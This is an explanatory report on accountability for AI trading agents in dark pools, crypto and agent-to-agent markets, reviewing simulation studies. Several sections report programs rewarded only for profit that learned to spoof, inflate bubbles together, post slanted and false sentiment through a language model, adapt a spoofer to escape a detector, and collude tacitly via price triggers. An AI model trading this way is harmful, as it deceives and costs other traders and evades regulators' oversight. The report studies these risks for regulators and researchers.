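# Accountability when AI agents trade in anonymous or opaque markets

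## What is an anonymous or opaque trading venue, and who can see what in it?

A trading venue is a place, now nearly always a computer system, where buyers and sellers of shares, crypto-assets or services find each other and agree on a price. In an anonymous venue, the parties do not learn who they are trading with. In an opaque venue, they cannot see some other part of the trade, most often the waiting orders. Both features are old and common. Stock exchanges rarely tell a buyer the seller's name, and large investors have long paid to keep their orders hidden.

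AI agents are a newer kind of trader. An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions, such as orders or payments, without a human approving each one. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. If an agent's trading breaks a rule, the design of the venue largely determines how much evidence there is to establish what happened and who should answer for it.

### How an order becomes a trade

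An investor who wants to buy 500 shares sends the order to a broker, the firm that holds the investor's account. The broker may pass it to a lit exchange, a venue that publishes its buy and sell orders before they trade. The public list of these orders is called the order book. Suppose the highest displayed buying price across all exchanges is $10.00 and the lowest displayed selling price is $10.02. Traders call this pair the best bid and offer. The investor can pay $10.02 at once, or post an order to buy at $10.00 and wait for a seller. The exchange's software matches orders by price and, at the same price, usually by time of arrival. Anyone can see the orders in the book, but not who placed them.

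A dark pool does not display orders before they trade. Its software holds the investor's order and looks for an opposite one. It often trades the two at the midpoint between the best bid and offer, here $10.01, which is a cent better for each side than taking the displayed price. If there is no seller, the order does not trade, and nobody outside the pool learns that there was a buyer. Investment banks run several of the large pools. The retail broker Stake lists Goldman Sachs's Sigma X2, Morgan Stanley's MS Pool and JPMorgan's JPM-X.

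In the United States, most small investors' orders to buy or sell immediately go to neither kind of venue. The broker fills them itself or, more often, sends them to a wholesaler, a firm that trades with retail customers from its own stock of shares. The wholesaler sells the investor 500 shares at $10.02 or slightly less, and no other trader can compete for that order.

Dark pools and wholesalers base their prices on those of the lit exchanges. A US regulation, the trade-through rule, reinforces this link. It requires every trading centre to have procedures to prevent trades at prices worse than a protected quotation displayed elsewhere, according to *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026). In that document, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, proposed abolishing the rule. It argued that fast connections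 and brokers' existing duty to seek the best terms for customers make the rule unnecessary. It also conceded that the rule had failed to encourage displayed orders, one of its aims, as the share of orders matched with undisplayed ones has risen consistently since 2005.

The undisplayed part of the market is now large. Off-exchange trading of all kinds made up 50.1% of US share volume in July 2026, according to Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026), a briefing from an exchange operator. Rosenblatt's *Let There Be Light*, a brokerage firm's regular survey, put dark pools at 18.56% that month and hidden orders on lit exchanges at another 12.26%. Its dark pool figure includes single-dealer platforms, where one firm trades against its own clients, so a count of only pools with many participants would be lower. For 2025, Rosenblatt put dark pools at 17.74% and all off-exchange trading at a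 record 50.61%. Most of the difference is wholesalers' business and trades that dealers arrange by hand.

It is less clear whether the off-exchange share is still growing. *Liquidity Landscape (US edition)* (2026), an outlook from the dark-pool operator Liquidnet, described activity moving back towards lit venues in the first part of 2026, yet by July off-exchange volume was again just over half of the total. In Britain, even the current amount of dark trading is uncertain. The Financial Conduct Authority concluded that dark trading in London may be up to three times as large as official exchange data suggest, because the data missed private trades that banks priced using London Stock Exchange prices but executed elsewhere (Holloway, 2026, *London Dark Trading Volumes Dwarf Official Figures, FCA Finds*).

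Crypto-assets trade in two ways. A centralised exchange such as Binance is a company with an order book much like a stock exchange's. It also holds customers' money and coins and records who owns what in a private ledger, jobs that share markets divide among several firms. A trade between two customers changes just that ledger. Only deposits and withdrawals appear on a blockchain, the shared public record that many independent computers keep.

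On a blockchain exchange, a program stored on the blockchain does the trading. Many of these programs have no order book. They hold a pool of two assets and set the price by a formula, the best-known of which keeps the product of the two balances constant. Suppose a pool holds 100 tokens and $200,000 in dollar-linked coins, so the product is 20 million and the price is $2,000 a token. A buyer pays in $10,000, which raises the dollar balance to $210,000. To keep the product at 20 million, the pool must now hold 95.24 tokens, so the buyer receives 4.76 tokens at an average of $2,100 each, ignoring fees. The price is then $2,205 for the next buyer. Anyone with a wallet can trade this way. A wallet is a pair of cryptographic keys with a public address, and opening one requires no name.

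Platforms where agents buy from agents have no standard design. In a simple version, a buying agent asks for a service, such as a dataset or an hour of computing, and one or more selling agents quote a price. The buying agent negotiates with a selling agent by exchanging messages, then pays by card or in crypto-assets. There may be no shared order book or published record of what similar buyers paid.

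### Who sees what, and when

The table shows the usual arrangement for each type of venue, though individual venues differ. "Authorities" means regulators and the police. The entries for share markets describe the United States.

| Venue | Counterparties | Venue operator | Authorities | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit exchange | Before: displayed prices and sizes, rarely names. After: their own trade | Before: every order, hidden ones included, and the broker behind it. After: every trade | Before: displayed orders. After: orders and trades linked to accounts | Before: displayed orders. After: price, size, time and exchange |
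| Dark pool | Before: usually nothing. After: their own trade | Before: every order and its sender. After: every trade | Before: nothing live. After: orders and trades linked to accounts | Before: nothing. After: price and size, without the pool's name; pool totals weeks later |
| Broker or wholesaler filling orders internally | Before: the firm sees the order; the customer sees only public quotes. After: their own trade | The firm is itself the counterparty | Before: nothing live. After: orders and trades linked to accounts | Before: nothing. After: price and size; quarterly routing percentages |
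| Centralised crypto exchange | Before: displayed orders, no names. After: their own trade | Before: every order and the account behind it. After: every trade | Before: displayed orders. After: the exchange's records, if it can be made to hand them over | Before: displayed orders. After: trades as the exchange chooses to report them |
| Blockchain exchange | Before: pool balances and, on many chains, pending trades. After: every trade, by wallet | Often nobody controls access; a website operator may see connection data | As the public, plus names from firms that know a wallet's owner | Before: as counterparties. After: a permanent record of every trade, by wallet |
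| Agent-to-agent platform | Before: offers and an agent's name or wallet. After: their own deal | Before: messages sent through the platform. After: payments and accounts | Before: nothing live. After: platform and payment records, on request | Before: listed prices, if any. After: usually nothing |

In share markets, the public relies on three kinds of disclosure. According to Apollo's *More equity trading volume is now off-exchange* (2025), firms report all off-exchange trades through a Trade Reporting Facility, including dark pool trades, negotiated deals and orders that brokers fill internally. Dark pools also report their volumes weekly, and the figures are published with a delay of about two weeks, according to Stake. Brokers publish where they send customers' orders. Clearpool's *Quarterly Order Routing Statistics* (2026) is a typical example, giving percentages for each main destination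 but no information on individual orders. An outsider can therefore learn how much of a given share traded in a dark pool, but not who traded it.

US authorities can see much more because the Consolidated Audit Trail records orders and trades and links them to accounts. No comparable record spans the world's crypto exchanges or the platforms for agents.

### Hidden identity, hidden orders, hidden reasoning

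People use "opaque" to mean several different things. One is hidden identity, where an observer can see a trade but not who made it. Blockchain exchanges are the clearest case. Their users are pseudonymous, which means each has a persistent label, the wallet address, that nobody has publicly tied to a legal person. An investigator can follow one wallet for years without learning who owns it, and the owner can open many more.

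A hidden order conceals the intention to trade until the trade happens, if it ever does. A dark pool hides orders from almost everyone, but its operator knows which broker or client sent each one, and the authorities can find out afterwards. On a blockchain exchange, pending trades are often publicly visible for some seconds before the blockchain records them, but the names of the people behind them may never become known.

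A venue cannot reveal an agent's hidden reasoning by publishing more information, because that reasoning happens inside the trader. An older trading program follows rules that an engineer wrote, and an investigator who obtains the code can look for an instruction to place orders and cancel them. An agent built on a large language model has no such line of code. It chooses through a calculation over billions of numbers, and any explanation the model writes may not match what produced the order. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a note on agents at brokerage firms, Ruppert warns that the agents' complicated, multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain. Ruppert is a senior official at FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers.

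Even when an agent trades on a lit exchange from an account in its owner's real name, an investigator may be unable to tell why it acted as it did.

### Why honest traders want anonymity

If a pension fund announces that it wants to sell 500,000 shares, other traders will sell first, or lower their bids and wait. If the fund then receives an average of five cents less per share, the announcement has cost its members $25,000. Revealing the seller's name can also give away the size of the order, because traders who know that a particular fund has begun to sell can guess that most of its holding is still to come.

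Some dark pools exist mainly to solve this problem. Cboe's *BIDS Trading* (2026) describes a pool for trading blocks (10,000 shares or more) anonymously, and reports an average block size of 22,404 shares. Even there, blocks made up only 28% of the volume. Across dark pools more widely, block trading fell to record lows as a share of volume in 2025, according to Rosenblatt's figures. The need to trade large orders therefore explains why dark pools were created better than it explains most of the trading in them now, although many of the small trades are presumably parts of large orders that a fund's software has split up.

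Individuals have a different reason for wanting privacy. Bank accounts are private by default, but a blockchain is a public ledger. Anyone who connects a name to a wallet address can read that wallet's whole history, including what the owner holds, whom they paid, and which causes they gave to. For someone with substantial savings, this is a physical risk as well as an embarrassment, because a thief can look up the balance in advance.

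The two reasons justify different amounts of secrecy. The pension fund needs to hide only from other traders, and only until it has finished trading. It loses nothing if a regulator can look up its name. The claim to financial privacy calls for more secrecy, because some of the people who make it have reason to fear their own government, and even a record that only the authorities can read is a threat to them. Much of the disagreement over identity in crypto markets comes from this difference.

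### Three kinds of misconduct and four tasks

Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to move the price for one's real orders. For example, a trader who wants to sell 1,000 shares displays orders to buy 50,000 just below the best bid. Other traders take this for strong demand and raise their own bids. The trader sells to them at the higher price and cancels the buy orders.

In wash trading, somebody trades with themselves or an accomplice to create false volume or prices. The owner of two wallets might sell a little-known token back and forth between them fifty times in a day, each time at a slightly higher price, until the token appears on lists of rising assets and outsiders start to buy.

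Tacit collusion occurs when firms persistently limit competition with each other without any agreement or communication. Suppose two dealers each buy a share at $10.00 and sell it at $10.04. Either could win customers by narrowing that gap and still make money. But each expects the other to match any cut at once, so neither makes one, and their customers keep paying the wide gap.

Holding someone to account for such conduct takes four steps. An observer has to notice that something is wrong, trace the trades to a person or organisation, prove what the law requires, and impose a consequence that reaches them. Each step can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. With the two wallets above, noticing may be easy because the fifty trades are on a public ledger, but tracing could fail if the owner never moved money through a firm that checks identity. The next step is to prove that one party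 controlled both wallets and meant to mislead, since many fraud and manipulation offences require scienter, a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness. Finally, a court order achieves little if the owner and their assets are beyond the court's reach.

Each form of opacity mainly hinders a different step in holding a trader accountable. Hidden orders make misconduct harder to notice, hidden identities make it harder to trace, and hidden reasoning makes it harder to prove, because a legal test of intent depends on what the trader was trying to do. Tacit collusion poses a deeper problem at the proof stage, because competition law mostly forbids agreements and tacit collusion involves none.

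### How far AI agents trade today

Trading by software is decades old, and professional firms have used machine learning in it for years. In 2026, ordinary customers became able to let a general-purpose AI model trade in a brokerage account. The retail broker Robinhood (2026) announced on 27 May that customers could connect agents of their choice, at first to trade only shares. The agent works in a separate account and can spend only what the customer puts there. The customer gets a notification of each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time.

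Robinhood's terms state that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents, a position that seven members of Congress questioned in a June letter to the SEC. The same announcement promises that, if a trade looks off, support staff can review what the customer asked the agent to do and what it did. It is uncertain how far that review can go with an outside agent, which runs on another company's model. Data the customer shares with that company leave Robinhood's systems and fall under its terms instead. Robinhood certainly has the orders, but the fullest record of what led to them is probably held elsewhere.

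Robinhood reported that by 29 September more than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. The accounts belong to roughly one in 200 of its users. Each account averages about 200 uses a day, but a use may be only a price check, and Robinhood did not say how many orders the agents placed or what they were worth. Also on 29 September, the company announced built-in agents that need no outside connection. By default, the customer must approve every trade these agents make, but can turn that setting off at any time. While it is on, the customer makes the final decision, so the product is not an AI agent in the strict sense.

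Other firms launched products for agentic trading in the same months. According to Miczulski, in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, an article on the comparison site Finder, the broker Public began rolling out agents on 31 March. The crypto exchange Coinbase followed on 11 June with a tool that lets users cap trade size and spending, and SoFi launched a product in late June that trades on rules the customer sets. Koltsova (2026), in *Your Next Toxic Flow Might Be Artificial*, reports that the trading software suppliers TraderEvolution and cTrader opened their platforms to agents in January and May, so brokers using those platforms can also have agents as customers. Brokerage firms' own use of agents appears to be at an earlier stage, as Ruppert lists trade-execution agents among the types that firms are "beginning to explore".

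*Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) reported in October that the large crypto exchanges OKX, Binance and Bybit have all added features for trading through agents. It quotes the head of the blockchain analytics company Nansen, who has a business interest in the sector, predicting that agents will be the normal way to trade by 2028. It also reports that, according to the research lab Transluce, AI agents repeatedly tried and failed to submit trades on the crypto exchange Quidax on 19 and 20 September.

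A centralised exchange can at least count the agents that connect through the channel it built for them. On a blockchain exchange, traders do not open accounts or accept terms, and a wallet address does not show whether a person or a program holds the key.

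## Can an AI trader manipulate prices without being told to?

A person who spoofs intends to mislead other traders, but a program that learns from its own profits could come to mislead them without anyone, including the firm that runs it, deciding that it should. Researchers have produced this result several times in simulated markets, with fake orders, slanted social media posts and price bubbles that several programs inflate together. It is much harder to establish whether this also happens in real markets.

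### How a program learns to trade

Most of these studies use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns over many repetitions to favour the actions that led to higher rewards. For a trading program, the reward is usually profit. The engineer decides what the program can observe, what it can do and how to calculate the reward, but does not specify the strategy.

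A common version is Q-learning. As the finance professor Itay Goldstein explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a 2026 European Central Bank forum, the program keeps a table of expected payoffs with one entry for every pair of state and action. A state might be "the price has just risen and the program holds no shares", and an action might be "buy 100 shares". The entry, called a Q-value, estimates the total profit from taking that action in that state and choosing as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the program corrects the entry it has just used:

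Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here, s is the state, a is the action, r is the immediate profit or loss, and s′ is the state that follows. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the new experience gets relative to the old estimate. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later profits count slightly less than immediate ones.

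Suppose the entry for buying in some state is $2.00, the learning rate α is 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.95. The program buys and immediately loses $1.00 because its own order pushed the price up. But it is now in a state whose best entry is $8.00. The new experience is worth −1.00 + 0.95 × 8.00 = $6.60, so the entry for buying rises to 0.9 × 2.00 + 0.1 × 6.60 = $2.46. The program has raised its estimate of an action that lost money because of the state the action led to. In many forms of manipulation, the trader similarly pays something to move the price and earns it back later.

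The rule is a trial-and-error way of solving an equation that Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, use to describe each trader's problem. With the same symbols as above, it reads:

V(s) = max { E[r | s, a] + γ · E[V(s′) | s, a] }

The value of a state, V(s), is the highest total a trader can expect from any available action, adding the immediate profit to the discounted value of the next state. Calculating this directly requires knowing how the market responds to each order. A Q-learning program instead replaces the expected values with averages of what it has experienced.

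The program sometimes exploits, taking the action with the highest entry, but it also has to explore by trying other actions. Engineers usually reduce the rate of exploration as the estimates improve. Exploring can lead the program to a manipulative sequence of actions that nobody suggested. If the sequence is profitable, the update rule makes the program more likely to repeat it.

### Speculators that inflate a bubble together

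Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji have studied whether several learning programs can jointly manipulate a price. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes their simulated market, which has three kinds of trader. Positive-feedback investors, or trend followers, buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Arbitrageurs bet that a wrong price will return to the asset's fundamental value, the amount its prospects justify, but constraints limit how much they can bet. The third group is a small number of informed speculators, played by reinforcement-learning programs.

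The team's earlier paper, on collusion, used what Goldstein calls reactive Q-learning, in which a program only responds to past outcomes. The newer work uses coupled Q-learning, or AI planning, which gives the program additional structure for predicting how a trade now will change the state of the market later. The ordinary update rule also counts future profit, as the worked example shows, but a reactive program learns that a distant state is valuable only by repeatedly going through the steps that lead there. This makes it slow to discover a plan that is profitable only at the end, and only if other traders act in step.

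According to Goldstein, when the fundamental value rises, the speculators buy heavily and the price rises by more than the value did. They then unwind their positions until the price returns to fundamental value, profiting from both the exaggerated rise and the fall. In slides for the same forum, Goldstein (2026) calls the reversal "crash-like". Speculators can also drive a price too low in the same way. Reactive Q-learning programs did not produce the same price path.

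Suppose good news raises a share's fundamental value from $100 to $104, and speculators buy at an average of $103. Trend followers notice the rise and buy too, pushing the price to $110. As the price falls back to $104, the speculators sell to them at an average of $107, making $4 a share. A trend follower who bought at $109 has lost $5 a share.

Dou explains that two obstacles should make this hard to do without an agreement. First, once the price is far above fundamental value, each speculator would do better to sell before the others, so a plan to sell together breaks down just when it has become valuable. Second, cartels usually punish whoever breaks ranks, but if somebody does so early, no large bubble forms and the others have little means of punishing them. The programs nevertheless learned to coordinate, without communicating, through rules that link their trading to price thresholds.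 Under a simple price-trigger rule, a trader holds back while the price stays within some limit and trades aggressively when it crosses that limit. This lets traders coordinate through the price, where human conspirators would use messages. Dou calls the rules in the bubble simulations "compounded" triggers, and Goldstein adds that simple triggers are not enough to sustain this behaviour.

The result depends on who else is in the market. According to Dou, the programs converge on these destabilising strategies when feedback trading, or trend following, is strong. This makes sense, because without enough trend followers nobody would buy at the inflated price. The researchers set the number of trend followers and the strength of their reactions, and these traders do not appear to learn from their losses.

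If this happened in a real market, it would be harder to notice than spoofing, which leaves a record of large cancelled orders. These speculators place real orders and complete them, so an investigator who looked at any one account would see somebody who bought on good news and later took a profit. The pattern appears only across several accounts and over time, and even if an investigator found it, there might be no intent to prove.

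### A trader that learns to slant its posts

A program can also move prices by influencing what other traders read. In a pump and dump, someone who owns an asset promotes it with false or exaggerated claims and sells once the price has risen. Byrd (2025) connected this scheme to autonomous trading in *The Accidental Pump and Dump*, a paper at a conference on AI in finance. According to Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Says Yes*, the paper shows that a reinforcement-learning trader can use a language model to influence the traders on the other side. The following figures come from an experiment of this kind that Byrd described in detail in a February 2025 preprint, *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*.

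Byrd replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight shares and one index fund, on five different days, through a simulated exchange. A learning program traded in this market about every 30 seconds. It used neural networks instead of a Q-table, which cannot handle prices and quantities that vary continuously. Each time it acted, it produced two numbers. The first was how many shares to buy or sell, within a holding limit of 1,000 shares in either direction. The second was a "sentiment" between −1 and 1, which the software translated into a phrase such as "extremely negative" and passed to a small language model with a request for a social media post in that mood. The reward was the percentage change in the portfolio's value. Byrd stresses that the program's only direction was to "maximize rewards" and that it had no information about what its two numbers did.

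The posts were meant for a second, simpler trader that did not learn. About once a minute, it read a sample of recent posts, used another language model to classify each as positive, neutral or negative, and traded in the direction of the overall mood. Byrd first ran 180 trials with both traders in the same market and posting switched off, then another 180 with the learning program's posts in the feed.

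When it could post, the learning program made 50% more profit on average, and its profit rose for seven of the nine securities. Averaging Byrd's means for each security gives a profit of about $803 per trial, up from $533. Byrd concludes that the program learned to choose moods that made the other trader buy or sell to the program's advantage. Some posts were false as well as slanted. One accused other traders of a pump and dump and cited a sale of 10,000 shares that had not happened.

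The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the 50% figure suggests. The learning program gained about $270 more per trial, but the trader that read the posts lost only about $2.50 more. Most of the gain must have come from elsewhere, presumably from the replayed historical orders, whose owners could not react to what was happening. Results also varied widely between runs. If the runs are treated as independent, the published spreads give the $270 difference a standard error of roughly $200, too large to rule out chance. Both conditions used the same days, so a paired comparison might be more decisive, but Byrd does not report one.

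Byrd also measured these profits on the same hour of trading that the program had trained on. In a separate test without the second trader, the program made about $20 on average in a later half hour of the same day, compared with several hundred dollars in the training hour, because it had mostly learned the details of that hour. Still, the study shows that such behaviour is possible with only a reward for profit, a channel to other traders, and no penalty for misleading them.

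This scheme is hard to investigate because half of it takes place outside the market. A complete record of orders would show only a trader with good timing. The posts would be on another company's servers, possibly under a pseudonym, and an investigator would have to connect them to the trades.

### Older simulations of spoofing and other tricks

The idea that a program could discover manipulation by itself predates the current generation of AI. *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020) used a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate strategies, discards the poor performers, and combines and alters the rest. The builder did not intend any manipulation, but the algorithm arrived at it as the most profitable strategy. The result comes from a single simulation run, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

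The same paper also reports that the algorithm did not find manipulation when its trades had no effect on prices. It could not have, because trying to manipulate a price that never responds earns nothing. Trades also have no effect on prices in an ordinary backtest, where a firm tests a strategy on fixed past prices.

In 2022, Byrd found something similar for spoofing. In a simulated market where other traders took account of the order book, a sufficiently capable reinforcement-learning program could inadvertently discover spoofing as the most profitable strategy. The other traders had to take account of the book because fake orders have no effect on traders who ignore them.

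*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how AI agents can harm or fail each other, describes two more results. In 2023, Shearer and colleagues trained a program to maximise profit, and it learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a published figure used to set payments in other contracts. A trader with enough money in those contracts can gain by moving the benchmark even if the trades that move it lose money. In 2020, Wang and Wellman set a spoofer against a detector that they repeatedly improved. The spoofer could adapt to escape detection, but its fake orders then moved the price less. This is mildly encouraging for surveillance, although the survey notes that more sophisticated strategies might not face the same trade-off.

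### From simulated markets to real ones

Researchers rely on simulation here partly because theory and market data are of little help. Goldstein points out that economists have no established notion of equilibrium for large learning algorithms that interact, so theory cannot predict what they will do. No available market data show which traders use which algorithms. An audit trail that links orders to accounts can reveal a suspicious pattern, but not whether a learning program, a fixed set of rules or a person produced it.

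Goldstein argues that simulations are nevertheless a more trustworthy guide to how AI behaves than laboratory experiments are to how people behave. The standard worry about laboratory experiments is external validity, or whether their results hold in real markets. A student playing a trading game for small stakes may behave quite differently from a professional with a career to protect. Goldstein writes that AI agents "do not know the difference between the two" settings, so the results are "quite credible" as a guide to real markets. Researchers can also repeat the simulations as often as they like at little cost.

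This argument has some merit. A Q-learning program in a simulation doesn't stand in for a real trading program the way a student in an experiment stands in for a fund manager. If a regulator obtained the actual program a firm uses and ran it in a test market, nobody could object that the subject was unrepresentative.

But the argument covers only the subject, and the simulated market also has to be realistic. This matters more for a learning program than for a person, because nearly everything the program knows comes from the market it trained in, and the same code would learn to trade differently in a different market. The team's results illustrate this. Collusion in the earlier paper appeared when random trading was low or high but not in between, and the bubbles depend on strong feedback trading. Applying either finding to a real market requires knowing how much of the relevant kind of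 trading that market has. Byrd acknowledges that it can be difficult to show rigorously that a simulated market is an adequate substitute for a real one.

More realistic conditions can also make learning harder. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) trained programs in a market calibrated to have realistic return patterns, where the programs' own trades moved prices. The programs behaved in broadly the right way but fell short quantitatively of a rational trader who fully understood the market. Their task was ordinary profitable trading. A joint manipulation that requires several programs to build up and unwind positions in step is presumably harder, though the planning version of Q-learning was designed for such problems.

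Whether a program learns to manipulate prices also depends on how the firm trains it. Random exploration with real money is expensive, so a firm is likely to do most of the training offline. If it uses plain backtests, the 2020 result suggests that the program will not learn to manipulate, at least until it goes live and continues learning. But a firm that trades in large amounts has a good reason to use a simulator in which orders do move prices, so that the program learns to keep trading costs down. In such a simulator, the program can also learn that it can move prices on purpose.

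A real firm could also add safeguards that these simulations leave out, such as reducing the program's reward when it cancels large orders, blocking certain sequences of trades, or having a person review unusual profits. Byrd suggests training methods that would build norms into the timing and content of posts. The programs in these studies were told neither to manipulate prices nor to avoid doing so, and there is little evidence on how well a program rewarded for profit would obey a prohibition.

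There is even less evidence about the language-model agents that brokers' customers now use. These agents don't start from an empty table. A language model has been trained on text about pump-and-dump schemes and the laws against them, so it would not need thousands of random trades to discover the idea, and it might also decline to act on it. Goldstein's argument about external validity is also weaker for these agents, because they process text, and the wording of a test can reveal that it is a test. Li and colleagues ran a simulated exchange in which ten language-model agents promoted and sold tokens, but they assigned the agents manipulative roles and state that their study does not test whether a model would invent the tactic unprompted.

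## Can AI traders collude when they cannot see one another?

Tacit collusion lasts only while each trader expects the others to respond if it cheats. It therefore depends on the traders being able to detect cheating, which is harder in an anonymous or opaque market. In simulations, however, trading programs have partly overcome this problem by monitoring prices. In very noisy simulated markets, they have made similar profits without any monitoring.

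### A cartel has to notice cheating

A cartel is a group of competitors who restrain competition and share the extra profit. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler argued that a cartel has to police its agreed price as well as set it, because each member can gain by secretly offering customers a better deal. Stigler pointed out that governments make this policing easy when they open sealed bids in public and name every bidder. The rule is meant to keep officials honest, but it also lets a bidding cartel learn at once who has undercut it.

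Suppose two traders each earn 10 per period while both hold back. A trader who cheats earns 16 in every period until the other notices. Collusion then collapses for good, and each earns 6. The discount factor is 0.9, so profit one period later counts for 90% as much. Holding back forever is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100, and the period after a collapse starts a stream worth 60. If the other trader notices cheating with probability q each period, the value C of always cheating is:

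C = 16 + 0.9 · [q · 60 + (1 − q) · C], which gives C = (16 + 54q) / (0.1 + 0.9q)

Cheating is worth 70 if the other trader always notices, about 78 if the chance of noticing, q, is 1/2, and 129 if q is 1/20. At q = 1/6, cheating is worth 100, the same as colluding. Below that, each trader does better by cheating, so collusion fails.

This calculation leaves out false alarms. A trader who can see only the price may mistake an ordinary price movement for cheating. If that happens with probability f per period, collusion sometimes collapses although both traders kept to it, and holding back is worth only (10 + 54f) / (0.1 + 0.9f). Comparing this with the value of cheating gives a stricter condition:

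q ≥ 1/6 + 2.5f

If false alarms occur in 10% of periods, the traders need to notice at least 42% of cheating to sustain collusion. They could not sustain it even with perfect detection if false alarms occurred in more than a third of periods.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how a cartel can survive false alarms. In their model, firms see the market price but not each other's output, and demand varies at random. When the price falls below a trigger level, every firm competes hard for a fixed time and then returns to restricting output. Because the price war is temporary, a false alarm costs the firms less than a permanent collapse of the cartel would. In equilibrium nobody cheats, but the firms must still fight these price wars because cheating would be profitable if they ignored low prices.

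The effect of anonymity on collusion therefore depends on whom the traders are hidden from. Hiding them from one another lowers q and raises f, which weakens collusion, while hiding them from the authorities does neither and protects any collusion that exists. On this theory, a cartel would be hard to run in a dark pool whose orders regulators can inspect later. It may be easier to run on a blockchain exchange, where members who know each other's wallets can check every trade but investigators struggle to identify the owners. A member could cheat from a new wallet, but the others might still see the effect on the price and respond without knowing who was responsible, as in Green and Porter's model.

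### Nasdaq dealers, named and unnamed

The best-known evidence from human traders comes from the Nasdaq share market in the 1990s. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar on a screen that showed which firm had posted each quote. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that for 70 of 100 actively traded shares, dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8. With only even eighths in use, the gap between the best buying and selling prices could not fall below 25 cents. The paper raised the question of whether the dealers were implicitly colluding.

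If the dealers were colluding, their convention was easy to police, because any odd-eighth quote appeared on the screen beside a name. Almost immediately after newspapers reported the finding in May 1994, dealers in several of the largest shares, including Microsoft and Intel, started using odd eighths, and the gap between buying and selling prices in those shares shrank by nearly half. The US Justice Department later sued 24 dealer firms, alleging that traders had telephoned and harassed colleagues who narrowed the gap, which would have required knowing who had posted each quote.

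After a reform in 1997, dealers could also post prices anonymously on electronic networks. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003), in *Market Maker Quotation Behavior and Pretrade Transparency*, found that dealers were more likely to use the odd price steps, and to narrow the gap between buying and selling prices, when they posted anonymously. This is what Stigler's theory predicts. But the dealers chose where to post, so anonymity may not explain the difference. A dealer who urgently needed to sell would have had a separate reason both to hide its name and to offer a good price.

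### Programs that watch the price

Dou and colleagues tested whether learning programs can collude in a market where traders cannot see one another's orders. They extended Albert Kyle's standard 1985 model of informed trading. In each period, the traders deal in a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. A few speculators, two in the main experiments, know what the asset will pay. Noise traders buy and sell at random. "Information-insensitive" investors, such as pension funds hedging a risk or small investors who follow price charts, buy more when the price is below its usual level and sell when it is above, whatever the news. A market maker, a firm that takes the other side of trades, sees only the combined order of the speculators and noise traders. It sets the price to limit both its holdings and its pricing errors.

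Each speculator's buying raises the price both pay, which reduces the other's profit. Suppose the asset is worth $1 more than usual, and every 1,000 shares of net buying raise the price by $1. If each speculator buys 250 shares, the price rises by 50 cents and each makes $125, the most they can make together. But if one buys 250, the other can make more by buying 375. The price then rises by 62.5 cents, and the speculator who bought 375 shares makes about $141, while the one who bought 250 makes about $94. If each tries to maximize its own profit, both buy about 333 shares and make about $111 each. Collusion in this market therefore means trading too little on good information, which also leaves the price further from the asset's true value.

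To measure collusion, Dou and colleagues place the speculators' profit π between two benchmarks, the competitive profit and the profit of a perfect cartel:

Δ = (π − π_competitive) / (π_cartel − π_competitive)

An index of 0 means competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. In the example, a profit of $121.50 each would give an index of 0.75. A high index can reflect a small gain in profit, since even members of a perfect cartel in this example make only 12.5% more than they would by competing.

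Q-learning programs played the speculators. Each could observe only the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. The team ran each experiment 1,000 times, continuing each run until no program had changed its strategy for a million periods in a row.

When there was little noise trading, the index averaged about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. To find out why, the team added an unexpected random order that moved the price against the speculators. When this order was about 0.25% of a speculator's usual order, the programs did not react on average. When it was between 2.5% and 15%, they traded more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts whatever its size, and then less aggressively, which is how a price trigger works. The team also forced one program to cheat for a single period. That program made more than usual at the other's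 expense, but in the next period both traded aggressively and made less than usual.

The most direct test of monitoring was to remove the previous price from what the programs could observe. The index fell to zero.

No program had to work out what its rival had done. Dou and colleagues explain the learning process roughly as follows:

1. Early on, the programs trade mostly at random. Against a rival that also trades at random, large orders do better on average, so the programs come to favour them.
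2. As exploration fades, both programs place large orders all the time. Prices move a long way, profits are poor, and the programs learn that a period following a large price movement is worth little.
3. The programs then lower their estimate of placing a large order after a small price movement, because it leads back to that unprofitable situation. Their estimates for small orders, which they rarely place, hardly change. Eventually small orders have the higher estimate, and both programs switch to them.
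4. After a large price movement, a large order still has the highest estimate. This leftover habit is the punishment.

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2021) found much the same in a market for goods. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, they put Q-learning programs in a setting adapted from Green and Porter's. Given enough time, the programs learned to collude without instructions or communication. Low prices set off price wars that were harshest at the start and then faded. Either cheating or weak demand could start one.

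Anonymity alone therefore does not prevent collusion, because the price can reveal enough about what a rival has done. Goldstein argues that regulators have looked for evidence of communication or intent because it was thought hard for people to collude without talking, but programs like these would leave no messages to find.

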